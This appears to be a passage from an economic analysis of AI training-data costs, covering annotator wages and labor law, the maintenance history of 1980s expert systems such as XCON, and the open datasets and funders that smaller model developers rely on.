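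Subcontracting is one way for a large buyer to get such a discount. GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies workers for Google products, hires some of them through at least seven staffing companies. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suspect that GlobalLogic makes those companies bid against each other on labor costs. Only a customer with steady demand for thousands of workers could support such an arrangement. But Google benefits only to the extent that GlobalLogic passes on the savings.

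The layoffs in Nairobi show how dependent workers can be on one large customer. An annotator with eight years' experience told WageIndicator that ordinary companies place no value on his skills. Workers in that position can hardly refuse a pay cut from the company that supplies most of the local work. But Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, says people who work directly for Meta tend to be well paid, and that wages are extremely low when the work is outsourced. If an outsourcing company sets one low wage for all its projects, its smaller customers benefit too.

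Vendors that set a common wage have a similar effect. When a vendor pays every worker on a type of project $20 an hour and adds the same margin for every customer, a startup pays the same hourly price as OpenAI. A vendor with the power to hold wages down may keep the savings as profit, but competition with other vendors pushes it to lower its prices for all developers.

*The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs reports that on December 4, 2026, the best-paying platform advertised pay 4.35 times as high as the worst-paying platform's for the typical kind of work open to US residents. The gaps below also include jobs in other countries, which widens them.

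| Expert field | Highest median rate per hour | Lowest median rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180, Handshake AI | $37, Invisible |
| Finance and accounting | $180, Surge AI | $18, Volga Partners |
| Law | $141, IXO | $20, RWS TrainAI Community |
| Software and IT | $110, IXO | $30, Rise Data Labs |

Some of this variation reflects skill, since "finance" covers both bookkeepers and fund managers. The rest suggests that workers don't know about better offers or can't get them, which gives vendors some power over pay. A small developer is at a disadvantage only if it can't use the same vendors as a large one, or if a vendor charges it more for the same workers. Advertised wages don't show whether either is true, because they leave out what the vendor charges each customer.

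### Competition for scarce experts

Experts have better alternatives than general annotators do. A doctor who dislikes an offer can see more patients, and a programmer can take another contract. Buyers who cut experts' pay should therefore lose many more of them than the customers on Mechanical Turk did. The engineers who moved from Scale to Mercor after complaints about pay fit this pattern, although one episode isn't enough to estimate an elasticity.

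The Mechanical Turk studies can't tell us how much power a vendor has over specialists' pay. Workers in those studies chose among tasks worth a few cents, one at a time and mostly without a screening interview, whereas a vendor interviews or tests specialists and then engages them for weeks at an hourly rate. A vendor could measure its power over their pay by randomly varying the rate it offers for the same project and recording who accepts and who stays. The Mechanical Turk studies are a better guide to general labeling where workers still pick up short tasks at a fixed price, and to the effects of unpaid time and poor information.

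When hiring experts, a small developer's main worry is that large buyers will push up pay. Suppose specialists in a narrow field offer 5,000 hours a week at $100 an hour. A large developer wants 4,000 hours and a newcomer wants 500. If the large developer then needs more hours and the rate rises to $150, the newcomer pays an extra $25,000 a week, while the large developer pays an extra $200,000 for the 4,000 hours it was already buying. Bidding up pay is therefore an expensive way to hurt a rival, but a large developer's rapid growth can still raise pay as a side effect.

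How much pay rises depends on the size of the field. Hiring a few thousand doctors to write medical questions would hardly affect doctors' pay in the United States, but the same number of research mathematicians would be a large share of their profession. Frontier developers are most affected, because their models have already learned what experts in larger fields can teach.

Small companies have complained about the cost of experts. In 2024, the head of CareYaya, which was building an AI trainer for dementia caregivers, told Goldman that labeling costs had risen 40% in a year. He was trying to reduce them by using healthcare students and professors. Goldman also reported that some companies share experts through a common platform. It is unclear from these few companies' experiences how much large developers contributed to the increase.

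Narrow products can also require fewer specialists. Sarah Gumpinger, whose company makes an AI system that gives feedback to people training for professions, told Cunningham that she needs senior experts to define a good answer. For the sample answers, she hires 25 to 50 people at the learners' level for each exercise, because AI-written answers are too predictable. If each person spent an hour at $20, a group of 50 would cost $1,000.

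### Lawsuits and the EU directive

Many vendors treat annotators as independent contractors. About a fifth of respondents to the 2025 US survey were contractors. In the United States, contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or insurance for injuries at work. If a court finds that a company controlled its contractors as an employer would, the company may owe them back pay.

Annotators have sued over pay for more than a decade. An early case, *Otey v. CrowdFlower*, concerned minimum wages for online tasks and was settled in 2015. A former worker sued Scale in California in December 2024, alleging misclassification and unpaid wages, and Surge faced a similar suit in May 2025. Some companies use contracts to limit their legal exposure. SOMO, a Dutch research organization, cites reporting that a platform used by Google made workers waive the right to take collective legal action.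 It also cites workers in the Philippines who said they earned less than the legal minimum wage labeling data for Scale.

Reclassifying contractors as employees would raise vendors' costs by a much larger percentage for general labeling than for expert work. For a US contractor who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay, paying for the waiting time would raise wages by 28%, and the employer's standard payroll taxes of 7.65% would bring the total increase to 37%. If wages make up two-thirds of the vendor's price, the price would rise by about 25%. For an expert who earns $100 an hour and has no unpaid waiting, the payroll taxes alone would raise the price by about 5%.

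The European Union's Platform Work Directive presumes an employment relationship when facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Workers can also demand explanations for important automated decisions, such as account closures. The directive covers online tasks as well as taxi rides and deliveries, and applies to work performed in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere.

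Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put these rules into national law, so it is too early to have measured their effect on vendors' costs. The effect on general labeling may be small because vendors can move much of that work outside the EU. They have less freedom to move projects that need German lawyers or native Polish speakers, but these workers can already command higher pay.

### Higher wages and small developers

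Annotation wages are a small part of a leading developer's total costs. If every price in OpenAI's planned $1 billion data budget rose by 25%, the extra $250 million would add about 2.5% to its combined spending on data and computing for 2025. Minimum-wage rules would add less, since much of the budget pays for experts, whom those rules barely affect.

The effect on the number of developers would also be slight. In the square-root model, if data makes up a tenth of the entry cost, a 25% rise in its price reduces the number of firms a market can support from 10 to 9.9. In Sutton's model of competition on quality, the price of data does not affect the number of firms in a large market.

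Higher wages may affect followers more, because their data bills can be large compared with their computing bills. If a developer spends $5 million on each, a 25% rise in data prices would raise its total spending by 12.5%. It could limit the increase by using free datasets or other models' outputs, as the Olmo team did, but some specialized products still need data from people.

Complying with labor rules could burden small companies more than paying higher wages. A startup that hires 50 annotators in five countries may need legal advice in each, which costs about as much for 50 people as for 5,000. Vendors can spread that cost across their customers, so stricter rules could push small developers to buy from vendors rather than recruit annotators directly. But a company need not be large to meet some higher standards. The four platforms that met Fairwork's minimum-pay standard, including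 Elharefa in Egypt and Translated in Italy, are regional or specialist businesses. Elharefa raised its overall score from one to eight out of ten after 14 changes to its terms of service.

Better working conditions could also offset part of their cost by improving the data. In the US survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those given a time estimate for each task often found it too short for accurate work. A developer that discards 30% of the items it buys could pay 25% more per item without raising its cost per usable item if the discarded share fell to 12.5%. Small developers that cannot afford to test every batch would gain most from more reliable work, but only if the extra money funds training and enough time for each task.

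## The history of expert-system maintenance costs

In the 1980s, companies paid specialists to help build expert systems, programs that did part of a specialist's job by applying rules that engineers had collected from specialists. The rules went out of date, and companies had to keep paying people to correct them. If that expense limited expert systems to a few large firms, the recurring cost of expert data might do the same to AI development today.

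### One rule, worked through

In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) use the example of a payroll program to explain what was new about knowledge-based systems. An ordinary payroll program contains tax rules but can use them only to produce paychecks. Someone would have to recode it before it could tell an employee how two more deductions would change her taxes. A knowledge-based system stores its rules separately, so it can use the same rules for both purposes.

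The best-known commercial example configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American manufacturer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it under the name R1, and Digital later called it XCON. Customers chose from about 420 parts for Digital's VAX-11/780 computer, and the factory had to work out which parts were missing from an order and where everything went. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, prints one of the program's 772 rules in English. In simpler words, it is:

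- IF the current job is to share out drives among the massbuses,
- and a single-port disk drive is still waiting for a place,
- and no dual-port disk drive is waiting,
- and the program has worked out how many devices each massbus should carry,
- and one massbus already has a disk drive and needs more,
- and the program has found the right type of cable,
- THEN put the waiting drive on that massbus.

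A massbus is a shared connection between the processor and its disk and tape drives. Suppose an order has two massbuses, one dual-port drive and one single-port drive. The rule does nothing at first because the dual-port drive is still unconnected, so the third condition fails. Another rule then connects the dual-port drive to both massbuses, as such drives require. Now all six conditions hold, and the program puts the single-port drive on one of the two massbuses. The third condition reflects the engineering practice of connecting dual-port drives first. If Digital had released a drive with three ports, this rule would not have applied to it, and someone would have had to write another.

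Much of this knowledge existed only in the heads of Digital's specialists. McDermott drew 480 rules from them and found that they were not used to quantifying what they knew. They also tended to remember exceptions only when they saw a faulty configuration, according to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history. Before the factory adopted the program, six experts checked its results on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. If all six checked every order, the test took 300 to 600 hours of their time.

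Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the field's founders, argued that an expert system's performance depends more on its knowledge than on its method of reasoning. Progress was therefore limited by how fast engineers could turn specialists' knowledge into rules, a limit he called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Representation in Knowledge Based Systems* (1985) describes the work as expensive and tedious. An engineer repeatedly interviews a specialist, encodes what he has understood, reviews the results with the specialist and corrects the rules.

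### Maintaining XCON

Digital's factories began using the program in January 1980. The first four figures below come from KubeDojo's history, which draws on a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital. The last comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules in the system |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 |
| End of 1980 | About 850 |
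| 1982 | About 2,000 |
| November 1983 | About 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

Some of this growth came because the program succeeded and Digital extended it to more of its computers. By November 1983, the program covered every system the company sold in significant volume and needed descriptions of 5,500 components.

Rewriting old rules was probably more work than adding new ones. Soloway and colleagues report that about half the rules changed every year, which at 6,200 rules means about 3,100 changes. The system had gained fewer than 900 rules a year on average over its seven years. If changing and testing one rule took one person a day, the changes alone would have kept about 14 people busy full-time. Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system (Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*).

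A larger rule base can also make each change harder, because rules affect one another. When two rules applied, R1 used the one that covered the more specific case. An engineer could therefore add an exception without changing the general rule, but a badly written exception could displace a rule that had worked. Among n rules, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might conflict, so growing eightfold from 772 rules to 6,200 raised the number of pairs about 65-fold, from about 298,000 to 19 million. McDermott had limited the danger by dividing the job into subtasks, so that only the rules for the current subtask could apply. Soloway and colleagues nevertheless found that XCON was becoming harder to change, although it still performed satisfactorily. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

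The work also required people who were hard to find. Most of Digital's first maintenance group were engineers with no background in AI, and Polit recalls that they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. Digital later set up its own training program, a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Some of the specialists who had configured orders by hand began reviewing the expert system's output.

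Digital could justify the upkeep because it had so many orders. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 of them with 95 to 98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to a Middlesex University teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The page doesn't explain how the savings were estimated, but even a much smaller sum would have covered the upkeep. At $100,000 a year each, the 14 people in the example above would cost $1.4 million. Digital kept going, and *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) looks back on a decade of building a core of such systems.

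The savings rise with the number of orders, while the upkeep depends on how many products a company sells and how often they change. A manufacturer with Digital's product range but a twentieth of its orders would save $1.25 million a year and still have to spend the $1.4 million on upkeep. This is an advantage of size, though few small manufacturers have a product range like Digital's, so most would need fewer rules.

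### Why most early systems fell out of use

XCON was an unusually large and successful system. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to trace more typical ones, an important subset of the commercial applications in a catalog compiled in 1987. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. If the losses came at a steady rate, about 20% of the remaining systems disappeared each year.

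The share of all projects that lasted was probably lower, because the catalog left out those that never produced a working product. In 1987, *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, by Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, still described its system as one of very few rule-based systems ever to enter operation.

According to Gill, most of these systems had met their technical and economic goals, which complicates the idea that they were abandoned because upkeep cost more than they were worth. They fell out of use because users did not accept them, companies could not keep the developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or priorities changed. Two of these reasons concern upkeep, but the problem was finding and organizing people rather than paying for them. A large company like Digital can train replacements, but a small company whose only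 knowledge engineer resigns may be left with a useful set of rules that nobody can safely change.

Engineers at Nokia had similar experiences. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes eight systems they helped build from 1986 onward. One supported the design of radio circuits. Building a prototype from experienced engineers' rules was fairly easy, but updating those rules became a problem, and users kept only the system's graphical interface. Another system applied a few thousand rules to Finnish farm loans. A bank put it into production, though its size made the rules hard to check and maintain. A third configured several hundred telephone exchanges and was used until Nokia's business in fixed exchanges declined.

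A small system could last if its subject was stable and people still wanted its answers. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, quotes engineers at the drug company Eli Lilly on a program that monitored fermentation tanks and saved one specialist 40 hours a month. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $24,000 a year, enough to pay for a few weeks of maintenance but not for a team like Digital's.

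### Cyc and the attempt to pay once for everyone

Each of these companies paid for its own rules. Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, wanted to write down the knowledge that all such systems lacked so they could share it. In 1984 he started the Cyc project to build a large database of common sense, such as the fact that a person cannot be in two cities at once. An archival essay on the website Neon Vagabond traces the idea to Lenat's earlier programs for mathematical discovery, which produced promising results but stalled once they had used up their starting rules.

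The economic appeal was that many users could share a fixed cost. If one project wrote down common sense and kept it current, a small company could build on the same foundation as Digital and pay only for its own specialist rules. In 1995, Lenat described Cyc as an investment in infrastructure. The essay concludes that, after 40 years of work, the project failed.

Even if Cyc had succeeded, users would still have had to write the specialist rules. *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF* (Russ, 2003) describes a test of KRAKEN, a Cyc-based tool meant to let experts enter knowledge without an engineer. Each expert entered only about five to seven rules in the test. At six rules each, it would take more than a thousand experts to produce a rule base the size of XCON's. More time would have helped, but Russ concluded that experts have trouble writing rules at all. He proposed having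 software learn the rules from examples, which people find easier to describe.

Language models learned a good deal of common sense from web text that developers mostly got for free. Anyone with an open-weight model now has the shared foundation that Lenat tried to build by hand.

### Many small systems and few lasting vendors

Expert systems spread to many users, not just a few large ones. In a review of the US market after 1989, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990) counted several hundred larger applications and several thousand small ones. The newsletter got its information from vendors and called its method "less than scientific," but other evidence also points to many small systems. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and built by one person. *A Survey of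 Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use across nearly every area of business.

British companies also built expert systems cheaply. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed them for a government research program and found that most systems had taken between three person-months and two person-years to build, and that their owners could manage the upkeep. Most companies used inexpensive British software on personal computers rather than American workstations. The systems were affordable partly because they were simple. High upkeep costs therefore seem to have kept small companies from building ambitious systems more than from having any at all.

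Vendors of expert-system software fared much worse. Gaines reprints a 1985 forecast that AI sales would reach $4.2 billion in 1990, including $810 million for expert systems. Gill, probably referring to the same forecast, writes that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be about a tenth of that size. By 2000, Teknowledge, one of the first companies in the business, had about 50 employees and $12 million in annual revenue. Gensym, one of the more successful vendors, had $36 million in revenue. An online list contained more than 60 products for building expert systems, but most of the companies behind them had disappeared. IntelliCorp, another well-known vendor, moved into general programming tools, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*.

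A market can become concentrated when its weaker firms fail and the survivors take their customers, but the surviving expert-system vendors also stayed small, so the record looks more like an industry that shrank. Maintenance costs may have contributed, but other things changed at the same time. Harmon (2017) recalls in *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems* that by the end of the 1980s most AI researchers had turned to approaches with better prospects for learning. Gaines adds that much of the technology survived inside ordinary business software, where nobody counted it as AI. No study separates these causes, so we can't tell from the vendors' failures how much of the decline was due to maintenance costs.

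Configuration software eventually reached companies far smaller than Digital. Datamation's *Configuring success* describes a manufacturer with revenues of about $70 million that bought a configurator as a very small part of a larger business software package. The vendor had spread the cost of the software over many customers, and each customer loaded only its own product rules.

### How far the comparison with post-training holds

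Expert systems and RLHF both rely on experts' time, which is expensive, and in both, experts can often recognize a mistake more easily than they can state a general rule. McDermott's team had to turn each correction into a rule that covered similar cases. In RLHF, the expert's choice between two answers is itself the training data, and the reward model generalizes from it. This removes part of Feigenbaum's bottleneck, but someone still has to write the hard problems and find people qualified to judge the answers.

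Expert-system rules and training tasks also both lose value, but for different reasons. Half of XCON's rules changed in a year, largely because Digital's products did, and an outdated rule could send the wrong parts to the factory. A training task usually loses its value because the model has learned to do it, and the model keeps the skill. Without maintenance, XCON would soon have made mistakes, whereas a model falls behind its competitors when its developer stops buying tasks. Falling behind matters much less to a developer that is content to follow the leaders.

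Some of what a model learns, such as tax rates or the commands of a software package, goes out of date as XCON's rules did. Developers can often deal with this by giving the model current documents, without paying an expert to rewrite anything. Models can also help maintain training data, as one did in the SWE-rebench project, and developers increasingly use them in place of human judges.

The largest difference is in how much each piece of expert work accomplishes. XCON's 6,200 rules only configured Digital's computers. Ouyang and colleagues began turning a language model into a general assistant with written examples for about 13,000 requests, only about twice the number of XCON's rules. This comparison overstates what the examples accomplished, because the model had already learned most of what it needed from web text, and the team later collected rankings as well.

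Generalization lowers the cost of expert knowledge per use, but it also gives larger developers an advantage that size did not bring in the 1980s. Digital did not sell XCON's rules to other manufacturers, who made different machines and could not have used them. Spending more on rules made Digital's own factories more efficient but did not win it customers for expert systems, so other owners of expert systems had no reason to spend more on theirs. By contrast, a frontier developer can sell a model trained on one set of accounting tasks to every company that keeps accounts, and can take customers from rivals whose models do the work less well. Sutton's model predicts that this kind of competition leads to escalating spending and few surviving firms. The history of expert systems therefore suggests that expert knowledge will need continual spending, but it offers little evidence on whether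 that spending will concentrate the AI industry.

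## Open datasets and what smaller teams have trained with them

The Cyc project tried to pay once for knowledge that every developer could use, but it failed. Open datasets have come closer, because a team that downloads one gets material that someone else has already paid to collect and clean. If small teams using open data can match companies that keep their data private, curation is a weak barrier, at least up to the level those teams have reached. Small teams have come close with general web text, but their post-training data depends much more on large companies, which either pay for it or build the models that generate it.

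### Choosing a filter for web text

Developers can't tell by reading a filtering rule whether it will produce a better model, so they train small models on competing versions of the data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built its FineWeb dataset this way. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes training two models with 1.7 billion parameters on each version. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, usually 28 billion tokens. The team compared the versions by the models' average scores on a set of public tests.

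C4, an older dataset, kept only lines that ended in a full stop or similar mark, since ordinary sentences do and menus and product lists usually don't. This rule helped more than any other C4 rule but removed about 30% of the text. Penedo and colleagues instead deleted a whole page if no more than 12% of its lines ended in punctuation, which removed only 10% of the text. Together with two other rules, chosen from 16 candidates, it removed about 22% and raised the average score by about 1%.

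The tests also showed that removing near-copies within each Common Crawl snapshot separately worked better than removing them across all 96. The team had expected removal across all snapshots to help, but it hardly improved the models. In one old snapshot, the pages that survived it were worse than the deleted ones, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Ettinger and colleagues later removed duplicates across the whole archive for Olmo 3, then deliberately repeated the best documents, so the FineWeb result doesn't hold for every recipe.

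FineWeb's experiments used more than 70 models and about 80,000 GPU hours on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, the price the Olmo team uses, that would cost about $160,000. Anyone can download the resulting 15-trillion-token dataset for free.

Selecting educational pages brought a larger gain. The team had Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to predict the scores. Running the small model over the whole dataset took another 6,000 chip-hours, or $12,000. Training a test model on the pages that scored at least 3, which contained 1.3 trillion tokens, raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. The filter favored history and education over business, finance and law, so a company building a legal assistant might have preferred the unfiltered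 version.

### Whether small tests can be trusted

A small team benefits from this method only if tests on small models predict results in larger ones. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *DataComp-LM*, using a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and a fixed training recipe so that only the data differed. They compared ten ways of curating the pool at several model sizes. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that the small models' scores tracked those of the largest models perfectly.

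| Parameters in test model | H100 hours per run | Cost at $2 an hour | Correlation with results at 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 26 | $52 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 billion | 240 | $480 | 0.96 |
| 2.8 billion | 740 | $1,480 | 0.98 |
| 6.9 billion | 3,700 | $7,400 | |

A team can therefore discard bad filters for about $52 each and save the expensive runs for the few most promising ones. This weakens one advantage large developers have in the economic model by He and colleagues, the ability to test data before paying for it. Testing with small models works less well for hard skills. These models often do no better than chance on mathematics and coding tests, so the Olmo team had to use indirect measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer.

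Li and colleagues also found that people's ratings of text quality were of little use for selecting training data. Paying more annotators would therefore probably not have produced a better web dataset. The best filter they compared was a simple word-based classifier, which worked better than asking a language model to rate each page.

Li and colleagues' final model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% after training with 6.6 times as much compute. But Alibaba's Qwen2, also with 7 billion parameters, scored 72%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model was weaker at mathematics and code.

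Developers have since improved on FineWeb and DataComp-LM, both released in 2024, often by building on them. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb, and *UltraX* (2026) uses it to test a method for editing web pages automatically. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes models built by a group of Swiss public institutions. In the two main stages of training those models, 47.5% of the text came from a filtered version of DataComp-LM and another 20% from a multilingual successor to FineWeb.

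Open text has also become more expensive to produce. In December 2025, Nvidia released more than 3 trillion tokens of generated and filtered text that took over a million H100 hours to produce, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). At $2 an hour, that is at least $2 million, nearly three-quarters of the computing cost of Olmo 3's largest model. The release lets all small teams use text that few of them could have paid to produce.

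### From volunteers to paid specialists

Early open post-training data came partly from volunteers. In 2023, more than 13,500 people wrote and rated about 161,000 messages for OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia, criticizes such early collections for their simple requests, weak models and limited quality checks. Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 still use about 7,000 items each from OpenAssistant, well under 1% of each model's examples.

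Other teams had GPT-4 judge answers in place of people. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use of the resulting data, so they returned to human annotators, recruiting over 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions through Scale AI and the translation company Translated. Three to five people judged each pair of answers. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed software engineering experience.

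The released dataset has 40,476 comparisons. A reward model trained on it scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests how well reward models pick the better answer. That score was about ten points above the best earlier models. Nvidia did not publish the cost of the annotation, but at an assumed $10 per judgment, it would have been $1.2 million to $2 million. A startup can download the dataset and use it commercially.

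Small teams also need to know how to use such data. The Allen Institute released *Tulu 3* (2024) with data, code and an account of what had failed, because most successful developers disclosed little about their post-training. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the institute's fully open models were competitive with GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper closed models, released the year before.

By the end of 2025, the Allen Institute's best model was close to a strong open-weight model of the same size. The table compares Olmo 3.1 Think with Alibaba's Qwen 3, both with 32 billion parameters, using scores that Ettinger and colleagues measured.

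| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Alibaba had trained Qwen 3 on about six times as many tokens as Olmo, which makes Olmo's result more impressive. But Qwen 3 was several months older, and Olmo's developers had used it to write the preferred answers in their comparison data and to grade open conversation during reinforcement learning.

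The last stage of Olmo's training suggests that computing power limited the team more than data did. The first version scored 72.5 on the AIME mathematics test and 47.6 on IFBench. The team then trained it for another 21 days on 224 chips, repeating the same tasks, and reached the scores in the table. At $2 per chip per hour, this extra training cost about $226,000. The model was still improving when the team ran out of computing power and stopped.

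Other open projects have had mixed results. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* reports an average score of 73.2 for its final reasoning model, which matches or beats open-weight models that use a similar number of parameters per token. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models still generally trail open-weight ones, although their own 8-billion-parameter model followed instructions better than every model they compared it with.

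### Shared practice tasks

Prime Intellect, a San Francisco startup, runs the Environments Hub, where anyone can publish or download RL environments. The company argues that large developers' spending on private environments makes it harder for open projects to compete (The Decoder, *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*). Prime Intellect sells computing and training tools, so it benefits when environments are free.

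The collection grew to over 400 environments and tests in the first two months, many from people who earned bounties, according to Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025), which also announces hundreds of thousands of dollars in grants. The company's later *Own Your Intelligence* puts the total above 2,500. In another announcement, Prime Intellect said it planned to use many of the contributions to train its own model. The grants are small next to commercial prices, since even $1 million would buy only 50 copies of ordinary websites at $20,000 each.

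Larger companies now share training resources too. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) describes the shared hub for environments that Meta and Hugging Face opened in October 2025. Nvidia's December release included 12 environments and about 900,000 tasks and prompts, according to SiliconANGLE, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) adds that the company's training software is also free. Nvidia used these tools to train its own Nemotron 3 Super model on 21 environment setups and 1.2 million attempts, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

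These counts are hard to compare with what frontier developers buy. At $200 to $2,000 each, 900,000 tasks would cost $180 million to $1.8 billion. But many of Nvidia's tasks are prompts in mathematics, coding, games and reasoning, whereas a vendor's task may involve hours of work in a copy of an office program.

### What remains scarce in the open

Expert judgments in open datasets go out of date. The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference compared answers from models that were popular in August 2024. Only 4,918 of their comparisons concern science and mathematics. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists even though they had the strongest models.

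Nvidia has paid for some newer expert work. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Nvidia's model for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and 200 new problems created with the mathematics professor Titu Andreescu. Anyone may reuse the problems and the training data, even commercially. Mathematics is unusually well supplied with training problems, though, because contests produce new ones with checkable answers every year.

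Long workplace tasks are rarer. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Apertus 1.5 on 3.7 million text examples, of which only about 30,000 were conversations with three or more turns. Models can generate some professional material. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia released artificial legal texts that had raised a smaller model's average on legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7. Those tests measure legal knowledge and reasoning, so a model can do well on them without being able to handle a case over several weeks.

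Will Brown of Prime Intellect, interviewed for Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, compares this kind of expertise to that of an employee who has been at a company for 30 years. Brown's company sells tools for training on a firm's own work, so the comparison suits its business. Volunteers can't easily supply such tasks because the people who know the work are employed elsewhere and the records belong to their employers.

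Private tests are scarce for a different reason. Brown treats a test as a practice environment that developers don't train on. Once a test is public, anyone can train on it, sometimes by accident. Xu and colleagues searched one multilingual dataset for overlaps with public tests and flagged 9,114 examples. From a sample of 100, they estimated that 71% of these were translated test questions.

The Olmo team set some tests aside until release. On two of them, the base version of Olmo 3 trailed Qwen 2.5 by more than it had on the tests used during development. The gap was 11.1 points instead of 2.8 in mathematics, and 18.5 instead of 8.6 in code. Olmo's developers may have fitted their choices to the tests they could see. But the tests set aside were also public, so Alibaba, which develops Qwen, may have trained on them, or they may have been harder. Only a secret test could distinguish between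 these explanations, and an open release can't include one.

### Who pays for open data

Most of the large open collections come from organizations with substantial funding.

| Open data | Size | Main funder or organizer |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | Hugging Face |
| Olmo 3's pool of cleaned text | 9 trillion tokens | Allen Institute |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons | Nvidia |
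| Nvidia's December 2025 release | Over 3 trillion tokens, 13 million post-training examples, 900,000 tasks and prompts | Nvidia |
| Apertus 1.5's fine-tuning text | 3.7 million examples | Swiss public institutions |
| Environments Hub | Over 2,500 environments | Prime Intellect and contributors |

Nvidia has a commercial reason to give data away. It sells the chips that most developers train on, so it gains when more companies can train models. That incentive may last for years, but Nvidia still decides what to release. For one recent model, it published only "major portions" of the fine-tuning data.

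Open post-training data also relies on other companies' models. Xu and colleagues had models from Moonshot, Alibaba, Google and MiniMax write reasoning examples and used OpenAI's open-weight models to rewrite other answers. In the data for Olmo 3's largest model, requests from chatbot users and OpenAssistant's volunteers make up only about 4% of the examples. If companies stopped releasing strong open-weight models, small teams would still have the existing datasets but no newer models to learn from.

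A dataset's license matters as much as access to it. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia's 13 million examples use only outputs from models whose licenses permit such use. Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers in old conversations with answers from other models before showing them to annotators. A company with lawyers can take such precautions routinely, while a small team may have to trust a dataset's license without knowing how the dataset was made.

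### Copyright and blocked crawlers

Some projects avoid copyright disputes by using only text that anyone may copy. Kandpal and Raffel, who estimated the cost of paying for training text, also helped build the Common Pile (2025), eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on it were competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, both from 2023. Common Corpus, a similar collection led by the French company Pleias, has about 2 trillion tokens, about a third as many as Olmo 3's final mix. A developer that needs more text has to repeat what is in the open collections, generate more or accept greater legal risk.

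Website owners can also object to AI training by stating in a file called robots.txt which crawlers may copy their pages. When an owner blocks crawlers, Xu and colleagues delete even the copies made before the block, which most established developers have not promised to do. Xu and colleagues also exclude paywalled text and datasets that forbid commercial use.

The treatment of website owners who have said nothing about the use of their data can affect how much is available for training far more than the treatment of those who object. In one collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues found that excluding sites that had opted out removed about 2% of the data, while keeping only sites listed in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%. A law that required proof of permission could therefore remove most of the open web from training, while a law that let owners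 opt out might remove little.

Open projects also face more legal risk than closed ones that use the same text, because an author can search a published dataset for her book but may have to sue to find out what a private one contains.

Licenses for popular sites cost far more than most small teams can pay. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, over 20 times the computing cost of training Olmo 3's largest model. A license to train on posts also doesn't normally include the right to publish them as a dataset.

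In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement was about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and the total equaled a third of the company's revenue that year. A similar claim could bankrupt a newcomer.

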